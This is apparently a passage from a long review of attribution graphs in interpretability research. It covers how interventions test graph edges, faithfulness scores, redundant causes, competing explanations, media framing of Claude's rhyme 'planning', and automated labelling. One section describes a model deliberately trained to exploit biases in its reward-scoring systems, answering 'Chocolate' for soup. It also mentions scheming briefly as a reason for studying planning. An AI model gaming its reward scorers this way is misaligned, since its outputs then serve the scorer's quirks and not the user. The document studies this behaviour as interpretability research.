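Luger and colleagues write that they still don't know how to decompose an attention layer the way transcoders decompose an MLP. They say that units like those of He and colleagues may split a single behavior, such as the copying in the Aunt Sally example, into many pieces. They also study one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss a head that attends to one thing when it is present and to something else when it isn't.

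Researchers still publish graphs without any of these repairs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, holds attention constant, as the original method does.

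## Do the edges predict what happens when the model is altered?

Researchers can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one feature changed, whereas nobody can rerun the Calderon case without the payments to see what the senator would have done. Rerunning the model lets them check whether an attribution graph, which is exact only for a stand-in model, also describes the original. Their results suggest that strong connections in a graph usually correspond to real effects a few layers later. The graphs are much less reliable about long chains and the size of an effect.

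### How an intervention tests an edge

Suppose a graph contains the path A→B→C→"Austin". To test it, researchers run the original model on the prompt, remove what A adds to the residual stream, and run the later layers on the result. They then check whether the activations of B and C and the probability of "Austin" fall as the graph implies.

Cross-layer transcoders make this harder, because each feature writes to many layers. Some of what A writes at layer 3 may represent something the original model computes from A's layer 2 output, so removing both as the model runs could remove the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a range of layers, calculating the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and holding them fixed. MLPs after that range respond freely. Attention patterns stay as they were in the unaltered run, so the test excludes any effect A has by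 changing where the model attends.

With attention fixed, a fall in B barely supports the graph, because B's input is almost a simple sum of what earlier components write, and the edge from A to B comes from the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers get the effect on B "for free". Falls in C and the output are more informative, because they require the original model to react to the change in B as the stand-in would.

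### Good rankings, unreliable sizes

Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to test how well the graphs predict such effects. They removed every feature in each graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on each later feature with the removed feature's total influence on it over all paths in the graph. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a graph gives four features influences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a fifth, and removing each in turn lowers the fifth feature's activation by 20%, 60%, 10% and 5%. Only the top two are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8. But the graph ranks the wrong feature first, and its values don't show that the second feature has at least three times the effect of any other.

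A correlation of 0.72 over so many pairs is good evidence that influence in the graph corresponds to something real in the model. Scatter plots for three of the prompts show few pairs with a large influence and no effect, or with a large effect and no influence. But some of the agreement is built in, since the pairs include features joined by direct edges. The comparison also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, because influence has no sign.

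The researchers also measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output. Influence through all paths predicted the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then by how active the feature was. So the direct edges to the output are a poorer guide to these effects than the whole graph.

A broader test is to make the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, then compare the effects at each later layer. This measures mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the two respond alike. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is perfect and predicting no response would score 1. A stand-in response of the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction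 would produce both figures.

The errors then compound from layer to layer. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can be catastrophically wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed divisors are the cause. The original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which limits how far a change can grow, but the stand-in keeps dividing by the old number.

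An arrow between neighboring layers has fairly good support, but a chain of arrows from an early word to the answer may cross most of the model. Even if each arrow is roughly right, the conclusion about how the word affects the answer can be wrong.

### Pushing hard, in groups

The interventions in published case studies usually look more successful than these figures suggest, partly because they are easier tests to pass. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their own case studies "very coarse". They typically changed a whole supernode at once, checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect.

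Changing a group of features together can't show which of them matters. If suppressing all six features in a box lowers the output, one of them may have caused the entire drop. If a test checks only the direction of the change, a fall of 5% and a fall of 90% both count as successes, even when the graph implies a particular size. Trying several ranges of layers and reporting the one that works best tends to overstate the effect, though the effect may well be real.

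The result also depends on how strongly a feature is altered. In the acronym example, the researchers reversed features instead of setting them to zero, so an activation of 4 became −4. The invented feature B from earlier has a threshold of 3 and stays on when A is set to zero, because its input falls only from 9 to 5. Reversing A lowers the input to 1, which switches B off. A reader who saw this result might wrongly conclude that B needed A.

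Reversing the "say _A" box, which contains a single feature, had only a minor effect on the answer at a strength of −1 but a clear one at −5. *DifFRACT*, which studies image generators, uses a strength of −80 for some interventions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but such strong interventions could also make a minor contributor look important.

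Some of the case studies pass a harder test, in which the graph implies that something should stay roughly the same. In the graph for the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one path starts from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" box or the "sport" box changed the answer a lot but had comparatively little effect on the other box. An experimenter can't get that result just by making the intervention stronger, so it is better evidence that the two paths are separate.

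### 36 + 59

The same team's study of addition shows how a successful intervention can encourage over-reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. In the graph, one set of features estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Both sets feed into features for the exact sum.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6. The features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while those for its rough size stayed mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model then confidently answered 98.

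With the 6 gone, the model seems to have added the remaining 9 to itself, which would explain its answer. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the last digit becomes 8, and the route for rough size still supplies the 9 in the tens place. From this result alone, a reader might think the researchers had discovered what the model does when it loses a digit.

If the same explanation holds for the other digit, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself, get 12, and answer 92. It answered 91 instead. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

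The failure doesn't count against the graph, which never included a rule about doubling the remaining digit. Both wrong answers begin with a 9, which fits the claim that one route handles the last digit and another the rough size. A person inferred the doubling rule from one striking number. With only ten possible last digits, a simple rule will often fit a single result by luck, and a second experiment of the same kind was enough to refute this one.

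Another intervention gave a less tidy result. When the researchers reversed the features that respond to a 6 and a 9 together, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. One might expect this if the model had lost precise information about the last digit but kept a rough estimate of the answer's size.

### Newer tests

Other researchers have since repeated this kind of test on different models. *DifFRACT* took 86 attribution graphs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], selected the 30 most influential features in each, and removed them one at a time from the original model. This gave 870 ordered pairs of features per graph. Attention was free to change after each removal, so less of the agreement was built into the test than in 2025.

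The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained features of the image and 0.55 for graphs that explained features of the text prompt. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect, mainly when the influence was small or moderate. On two other image generators, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies and may not be typical. Still, the results suggest that the figure of 0.72 was not a fluke of one laboratory's model.

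An average of this kind is little help in judging a single published graph. A graph with a correlation of 0.9 looks as convincing as one with a correlation of 0.3, and readers can't tell them apart unless the researchers report the test for that graph.

Der and colleagues tested their graphs of whole conversations with language models. They gave a feature a small push throughout one turn and measured the change in the input to a later feature. Across 300 conversations, the weights of the 40 strongest edges in each graph agreed substantially with the measured effects, but the agreement fell as conversations got longer. The researchers attribute this to indirect effects that a linear approximation leaves out. They tested only the strongest edges, so it's unclear from this test how far to trust the weaker ones.

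*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it re-expresses a model's internal state at one layer instead of imitating an MLP. The main ones Li tested, on the small language model Pythia-70M, keep only the 16 highest-scoring features at each token position and set the rest to zero.

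Li set one feature to zero and used the graph to predict how the features at the next layer would change. The median error was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the score for predicting no change. Even one layer away, the graph's predictions were only a little better than assuming no change.

The cutoff causes this. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 10, 6 and 5.9. If an intervention lowers the 6 to 5.8, the graph implies that this feature falls by 0.2. Instead, it falls from 6 to 0 because it is no longer in the top two, and the third feature rises from 0 to 5.9. Zeroing one feature changed which features were kept at the next layer in 84% of cases.

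The error was only 0.075 for a pair of autoencoders without this competition, which keep every feature with a positive score. It was also tiny when Li weakened a feature by 10% instead of removing it. So the edges were accurate for small changes, and the poor result came mostly from features switching on and off. Cross-layer transcoders fall between the two designs. Their features don't compete for a fixed number of places, but each one jumps from zero to its threshold when it switches on. A graph that includes only active features doesn't show when an inactive one is just below its threshold.

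Li then corrected the graph by adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and selecting the top 16 again. This cut the error from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li put the predicted features back into the model to forecast its preference for the correct verb form, the corrected version did worse, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

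The explanation involves the part of the model's state that the features don't capture. In the real model, this part also changes after an intervention and cancels some of the effect of features switching on and off. Li's forecast held this part constant, as Ameisen and colleagues' stand-in does with its error nodes. A graph can therefore correctly predict which features will change but mispredict what the model will do, or the reverse.

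*Circuit-Diff* (2026) alters the model more permanently, by editing a single fact in its weights. The researchers kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the graphs' replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighboring facts. A graph made with an old transcoder can therefore be wrong about the part of the model that was changed, even when completeness, one of the usual quality scores, barely drops.

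### Causes with a backup

Interventions can also miss real causes. On the grill with two burners, shutting off either one left the meat well done, although both were heating it. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who alter a network one part at a time will overlook such causes, and notes that redundancy is common in neural networks.

A related problem occurs when one cause acts only if another fails. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that take over when others stop working. If a backup head takes over completely, removing the main head leaves the output unchanged. To see the backup head's effect, researchers have to remove the main head first.

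Attribution graphs have an advantage here. They record contributions, so they show the edges from two redundant features if both are active. An intervention's failure to change the output therefore doesn't prove that the edge was wrong. The high-scoring "state" group in Llama's Dallas graph, for instance, may have failed its test because the model had another route to "Austin", not because the scores were misleading.

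This makes the graphs harder to refute. If researchers count a positive result as confirmation and explain away a negative one with an unseen backup, no experiment can count against a graph. To avoid this, they need to look for the backup, for example by removing the original feature and the suspected backup together.

An experiment in *DifFRACT* shows why it helps to alter features in combination. In one graph, a feature active on the word "dog" had negative edges to features for cats, which suggests that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of attempts. The interventions also differed in strength, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it is evidence that the feature contributes in a way that testing it alone would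 not have revealed.

Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers would then consistently miss the same kinds. They can also miss a redundant cause that has a small effect, since they normally ignore effects below some cutoff. This weakens the reply that even a redundant cause should have some effect because effects in neural networks vary by degree. Mueller does accept that effects in a network usually add up, and that nobody had yet shown a case like the two burners in a large language model.

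Even if every edge in a path is accurate, the last node may not depend on the first. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had stayed put. Mueller recommends treating each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it joins, and assuming nothing about whether nodes connected only through others depend on each other.

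Keeping only the nodes that affect the output when removed would leave out much of the explanation. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, but its feature for "the next number" had no apparent source. Mueller traced the inputs to that feature and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. These steps explain how the model builds the feature, whether or not removing any one of them would change the answer.

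### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0.

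They first deleted different parts of the network and checked whether the remaining circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its behavior. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Interventions did not show which method the network used to compute XOR. The researchers wrote down two possible methods. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. For each method, they looked for neurons that could serve as its intermediate steps, then changed those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the method required. Both methods passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159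 ways.

Larger networks had more circuit explanations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which offers some hope for language models because they use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

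The result doesn't transfer directly to attribution graphs. Given a prompt and a transcoder, the edge formula produces exactly one graph. But researchers have to train the transcoder, and different training runs can produce different transcoders. Li trained the same type of autoencoder several times on the same model, starting from different random numbers. Matching features one to one recovered only 22% of one run's graph from another's, as measured by squared edge weights. Allowing combinations of features raised this to 57%.

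The graphs from different runs therefore seem to describe partly the same computation using different units. This gives more reason to trust what they show about the computation than to trust the individual boxes. When a graph shows a feature for some concept with an arrow to another, it may reflect one training run as well as the model.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a model needs a single explanation. On a practical view, an explanation needs only to predict and control the model, and several may do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Researchers who want a single true account could adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation won't be enough, because simplicity did not single one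 out in these experiments.

The practical view is reasonable for someone who wants to stop a model from making a particular mistake, but it doesn't help a reader who reads a diagram as showing how the model reached its answer, because that reader wants to know which of the competing accounts is true.

### Readable circuits

People can only read small diagrams, but small circuits often leave out much of what produces a behavior. To measure how much, researchers can set everything outside a circuit to its average value and see how much of the model's performance on a task remains. A faithfulness score of 1 usually means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than when the circuit is also set to its average values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that in one approach to building feature circuits, the circuits that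 the researchers interpreted scored 0.21.

With a score this low, a reader shouldn't take the circuit for the main explanation. Its nodes may still all be real contributors, just as a list of a company's three largest shareholders can be accurate even if they own only a fifth of it.

A high score can mislead as well. Suppose a circuit leaves out one node that raises the correct answer by 5 and another that lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete, although each missing node matters. A program that searches a large graph for a small circuit with a good score has many chances to find omissions that cancel. A stricter test would remove different subsets of the omitted nodes and report the worst result.

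### From relation to general rule

The tests support the weaker of the six claims much better than the stronger ones.

| Claim | What the tests allow a reader to say about the original model |
|---|---|
| Relation | A strong edge between features a few layers apart probably reflects a real effect. A missing edge doesn't rule one out, since attention or an inactive feature may carry it. |
| Direction | Any effect runs from the earlier feature to the later one, because the model computes its layers in order. |
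| Contribution in this case | Larger contributions in the graph tend to go with larger effects. The exact sizes are unreliable, especially over many layers. |
| Counterfactual dependence | The outcome depends on a feature if changing that feature changed it, but only for the kind and strength of change that someone tried. |
| Main explanation | One successful intervention isn't enough. Researchers must also test the rival causes, separately and together. |
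| General rule | Results from one prompt can suggest a rule, but only tests on other prompts can support it. |

The acronym experiment shows that "Digital" contributed to the "say DA_" group in the original model, and that the group's activity depended on "Digital" not being reversed. It doesn't establish that the group would have become inactive if "Digital" had been removed rather than reversed, or that "Digital" mattered more than "Analytics".

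## How do attribution graphs become stories about what a model thinks?

Readers of the research papers can compare an attribution graph with the interventions that test it, but someone who hears about the same work from a magazine may get only a few sentences about what the model "planned" or "thought". For example, in March 2025 Anthropic published the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers had strong evidence that Haiku planned one particular rhyme and weaker evidence that it usually does so, but public accounts mostly left out that difference.

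### Rabbit or habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

In the graph, however, paths led back from "rabbit" to features that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which fed features for saying "rabbit" just before the last word. This supports one of the six claims, that the earlier features contributed to "rabbit" in this case, and only in the stand-in model. The researchers described the evidence as "consistent with" planning.

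They then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words while boosting one for "green", making this change at one token at a time. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. So the rhyme depended counterfactually on features active a line earlier.

A model could choose the last word of a line early without that choice affecting the rest of the line. To check for this, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like", and found the same "rabbit" features contributing to features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to wording that suited "habit". These results make "planning" a reasonable word for what happened in this couplet.

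It is harder to say how often Haiku plans its rhymes. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" and got a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that such features can control the ending of many poems, but not that Haiku plans 70% of its rhymes, because the researchers supplied the plan. When they looked for words Haiku had planned itself, they found them in about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed the planned words in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan.

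The paper accordingly states that the model "often" activates such features. But in the less careful closing discussion, the researchers write that "models", not just Haiku, "think ahead" about their goals and select "goal-maximizing behavior". The broadest version of the claim was therefore in the paper before any journalist wrote about it.

### From "often" to "will"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for the public, qualifies two of its three main findings. It says that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and that "on occasion" it makes up an argument to agree with the user. But it states without qualification that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The next sentence explains that the evidence comes from poetry, but the summary doesn't mention that the researchers found planned words in only half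 of the poems.

Billy Perrigo's Time article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, presents the finding as a story about scientists who expected little from a silly couplet and got a surprise. He writes that they "observed Claude planning ahead". They observed active features and the effects of changing them, and interpreted these as planning. Perrigo gives readers some means of judging that interpretation by describing the interventions, including one in which suppressing the rhyme feature produced "jaguar". But he also writes that the tool shows the network's activity "in perfect HD". Anthropic's researchers can read every number inside the model, but the features belong to an imperfect imitation of it. Perrigo later quotes Anthropic's admission that the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

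In Fortune, Kahn's (2025) *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* limits the claim about planning to certain kinds of tasks and explains that the method is an approximation that leaves out attention. Kahn doesn't mention the interventions on the poem, though, so readers can't tell why they should believe there was a plan. He also writes that the work shows how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" operate, although the rhyme evidence came from one model.

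| Account | Wording | Widest claim | What readers learn about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | "the model often activates features corresponding to candidate end-of-next-line words" | General rule for Haiku, softened by "often" | Interventions; planned words in about half of the poems |
| Anthropic | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | General rule for Claude | Interventions; only a fraction of the computation captured |
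| Perrigo | "they observed Claude planning ahead" | Main explanation of one line | Interventions; only a fraction of the computation captured |
| Kahn | "some longer-range planning, at least when it comes to certain kinds of tasks" | General rule, probably for most language models | No interventions on the poem; an approximation without attention |

Parts of the trade press added motives. The headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies", and The Decoder, in *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, took the interventions as a sign of "deliberate planning". The interventions show that early features affected later words, but they can't show that the model was hiding anything. We would expect this addition from Ryan's account of how people build stories, since inferring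 motives is one of the steps.

Anthropic's public summary of a second finding left out a competing explanation. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as well as direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the answer depended on the intermediate step, but the shortcut may still have contributed.

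As with the news diagrams, much of the story came from the words, and readers could pick up all of these claims without looking at the arrows.

### Rhyming without much planning

Kahn's guess about other models can be tested. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who also worked on the Haiku study, examined five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. They first set two conditions for planning, inspired by the Haiku case. A representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that leads up to the word (backward planning).

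These conditions rule out a common kind of evidence from probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's future words from its internal state. Probes often succeed, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for couplets. Its stricter test is to replace the model's state at one position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, and see whether the ending changes to match.

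The Qwen models did plan over very short distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest two always chose "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five often corrected wrong choices.

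On couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs mostly showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line, though the model rhymed about 60% of the time. Towards the end of that line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought forward the rhyming sound. This is roughly the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku but did not find.

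Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The words in the middle of the next line changed too, and Hanna and Ameisen could easily have stopped there and reported that the models were writing towards the new rhyme.

But the researchers also checked whether the new wording made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from each line and had the models finish it while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models reached that rhyme about as often from the original wording as from the altered wording. Without steering, they still ended the altered lines in the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The models had changed their words without preparing for the new ending, so there was little evidence of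 backward planning.

The result shows that a model can rhyme fairly well with little planning, which counts against treating planned rhymes as something language models do in general. It doesn't refute the Haiku finding, because the researchers didn't test Haiku. They also found hints that larger Qwen models prepare short phrases such as "in the night". The result also suggests a stricter test for Haiku. After the injection of "green", one of Haiku's lines read "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which seems to lead up to its last word. Removing that word and comparing the new wording with the old would show how much it helped shape the line.

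*What's the plan?* (2026) finds more planning in open models. It also requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement may come partly from how strictly each team tests whether a model prepares for the end of a line while writing the middle.

The word "planning" also covers a wide range of behaviour. One of the researchers, in a comment reproduced in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's work, describes how Claude chooses "An" because it is about to write "astronomer", and calls this "very, very small scale planning". Hanna and Ameisen study planning partly because of scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. Someone who reads that AI "secretly plans ahead" is more likely to imagine scheming than a model choosing "an"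 over "a".

### Stories in the drawing

Researchers add some of the story when they label the graph. Hanna and Ameisen note that the planning features in both studies seem to represent a word whether or not the model is planning to use it. The "green" feature, for example, is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. A label such as "planned word" therefore includes the researchers' conclusion about what the feature was doing at the line break. That conclusion may be right, but a reader who sees it on a box in the graph might think the program measured it.

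Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say they made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled addition features from examples of ordinary text. They thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 end in 5, but the feature responds only to the first. The researchers caught the error because they could run the model on every pair of numbers up to 99. They suspect that labels are much worse for something like refusal, where there is no complete list of cases to check.

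In the simplified acronym drawing, the layout also makes the arrows seem to climb from the prompt towards a goal. The program works backwards from a word the researchers have chosen and keeps whatever most influenced it, so everything left in the graph looks like preparation for that word.

Some of the remaining features don't fit a simple story, however. Shortly before Haiku wrote "rabbit", a feature that makes that word less likely was active. The summary "Claude planned to say rabbit" leaves this feature out. Another feature made "Austin" less likely just before the model answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

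Researchers sometimes draw links that the edge rule doesn't cover. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, features for opposites seemed to lead from "small" to "large" by changing where the model attended. The graph can't show this because it holds attention constant, so Lindsey and colleagues added a dotted line. They used another dotted line for an indirect route in which one feature suppresses a second that would have suppressed a third. The paper explains both, but someone who sees only the picture couldn't tell that the dotted lines stand for two different things, or that one of them isn't in the attribution graph.

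The choice of examples matters even more. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that they are "undoubtedly a biased sample". A graph with a clear sequence of steps is more satisfying than a tangle of weak contributions, so the published examples probably make language models look more orderly than they are.

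The researchers repeatedly warn readers that these stories are incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues describe their examples as "necessarily simplified stories" of even the limited understanding that the graphs provide. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "almost always more to the mechanism than the narratives we use". They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't change them to suit the results, though they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance.

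### Pleasing stories and useful analyses

The machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra had raised a broader worry two years earlier. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra recalls that Europeans once thought a bird was honored to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest, because it could show hospitality by raising the chick. The story fitted what people saw, since the bird did diligently feed the chick. People understood that the cuckoo was exploiting its host only once they had an account of how the behavior evolved. Saphra argues that people who study a finished neural network without considering how it developed during training will likewise struggle to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

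Interpretability researchers can respond to the worry about over-reading by testing their stories with experiments, which is why Hanna and Ameisen insist that claims about planning need causal evidence. The Haiku case is a fairly good example of this response succeeding. The researchers expected improvisation, found something else, and then made changes to the model that could have disproved the new story.

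Interventions only help, though, if they test the part of the story that people care about. Changing the rhyme features in Qwen changed both the rhyme and the rest of the line, which fits a story about writing towards a goal. Only the further check on the wording gave evidence against that story. The "rabbit" experiments could not have contradicted the claim that Claude plans "secretly", because nobody specified what the model would do differently if it weren't secretive.

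Saphra's point about training also holds despite the reply. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. One of these was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

Features for the scoring biases contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate", while features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer depended on them. The tempting explanation, that the model was pursuing its hidden goal, leaves out the larger contribution from the cooking features.

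To explain the stronger route, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training built a bias toward chocolate into the model's general handling of recipes. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the model's history, so altering the finished model can't confirm it. Comparing copies saved at different stages of training might help confirm it.

### Labels written by programs

People may choose labels because they make a good story. One remedy is to let programs choose the labels. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automate the grouping of features and the description of each group. For each group, they give a language model texts with the words that contributed most to the group's activity highlighted, and the model proposes a description. Another model gets the description and the same texts without highlights, and predicts how much each word contributed. The description scores higher when the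 predictions are closer to the real contributions. A similar procedure tests descriptions of how the group affects the output.

This makes a label testable. Arora and colleagues used it to compare human and machine descriptions of eight groups in the Dallas example, including "Texas" and "say Austin". The scores are correlations, so 1 would mean perfect predictions. Human and machine descriptions predicted what activates a group about equally well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.77, but human descriptions were worse at predicting what a group does to the output, averaging 0.65 against 0.81. The human description of the "say a capital" group scored 0.52 on its output effects, even though the group's name seems to state what it does.

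The comparison somewhat favors the machine-written descriptions, because the program samples several and keeps the best. A good score also doesn't guarantee that readers will understand a description correctly. Another language model then condenses the best descriptions into a summary that is easier to read, and the story can change at this step too.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to name the groups. Its program checks where each feature is active on several related prompts before labelling it. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on the word "is", so someone looking at that prompt alone might label it "is". On the other prompts it is active on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before the word "capital". The program therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

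To test the labels, the researchers tried to make Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model, answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed the features labelled as belonging to the original state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to "Austin" in 40 of 49 cases with the program's groups for Texas, and in 38 with groups made by a person. Random sets of features of the same size never worked, and choosing the most influential features regardless of label worked at most six times. The labels therefore carried information about which features control the answer.

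That is a stronger check than asking whether a drawing looks sensible, but it has limits. People had labelled only the Texas graph, so the program supplied the features to suppress in both versions. The researchers also amplified features by a factor of 20 and, when that failed, searched for a better strength, though they ran the same search for the random sets. The labels worked much less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded in 73% of cases across all pairs of states, but in only 19% when the question was about a painter's first name.

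*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* uses graphs whose nodes represent whole token positions, and it relies less on the labels of individual nodes. It studies models that answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt, and treats the overall shape of a graph as a sign of whether the model reasoned soundly. The researchers test this reading by checking whether the shape predicts the model's failures. If it does, the shape could be a useful warning even if nobody can say what each node means.

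But a successful prediction of this kind is a correlation across many graphs, even though each edge represents a contribution within a single graph. A difficult question might produce both an unusual graph and a wrong answer. To show that the unusual pattern caused the mistake, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the answer improved.

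## What helps readers stop at what an edge shows?

Researchers have tested a few ways to help people draw sounder conclusions about causes from pictures, but not from network diagrams. For attribution graphs, most remedies are proposals that nobody has tested on readers, though some published graphs already follow one or two of them.

### Showing the comparison

If a chart shows that students who ate lunch after a test got low marks, a reader might blame hunger. If the chart also showed that similar students who ate before the test did just as badly, hunger would look like a poor explanation.

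Wang, Borland and Gotz tested this idea in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024) with 32 people who had or were studying for a university degree. Participants saw bar charts, line charts and scatter plots in three versions. The first showed only the group of interest, and the second added a chart of everyone else. The third split everyone else into two charts, one for the people most similar to the group of interest on all the other variables and one for the rest.

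The matched comparison improved answers to broad questions about cause, such as how a chart would change if the people in it got divorced. It made no significant difference overall to simpler predictions. When asked later, participants recalled an average of 1.78 datasets seen with the matched comparison, 0.69 seen with everyone else in one chart, and 0.38 seen with the single chart. The matched version also had the most charts, which may account for some of the benefit.

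The researchers note that they measured whether people could find causes, not whether the charts kept them from seeing false ones. Their earlier work addresses over-reading more directly. In *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024) describe a test of CoFact, a program that adds a matched group whenever a user filters the data. Users who saw that group were significantly better at recognizing correlations that other variables explained, while users who did not see it were more likely to mistake those correlations for causes.

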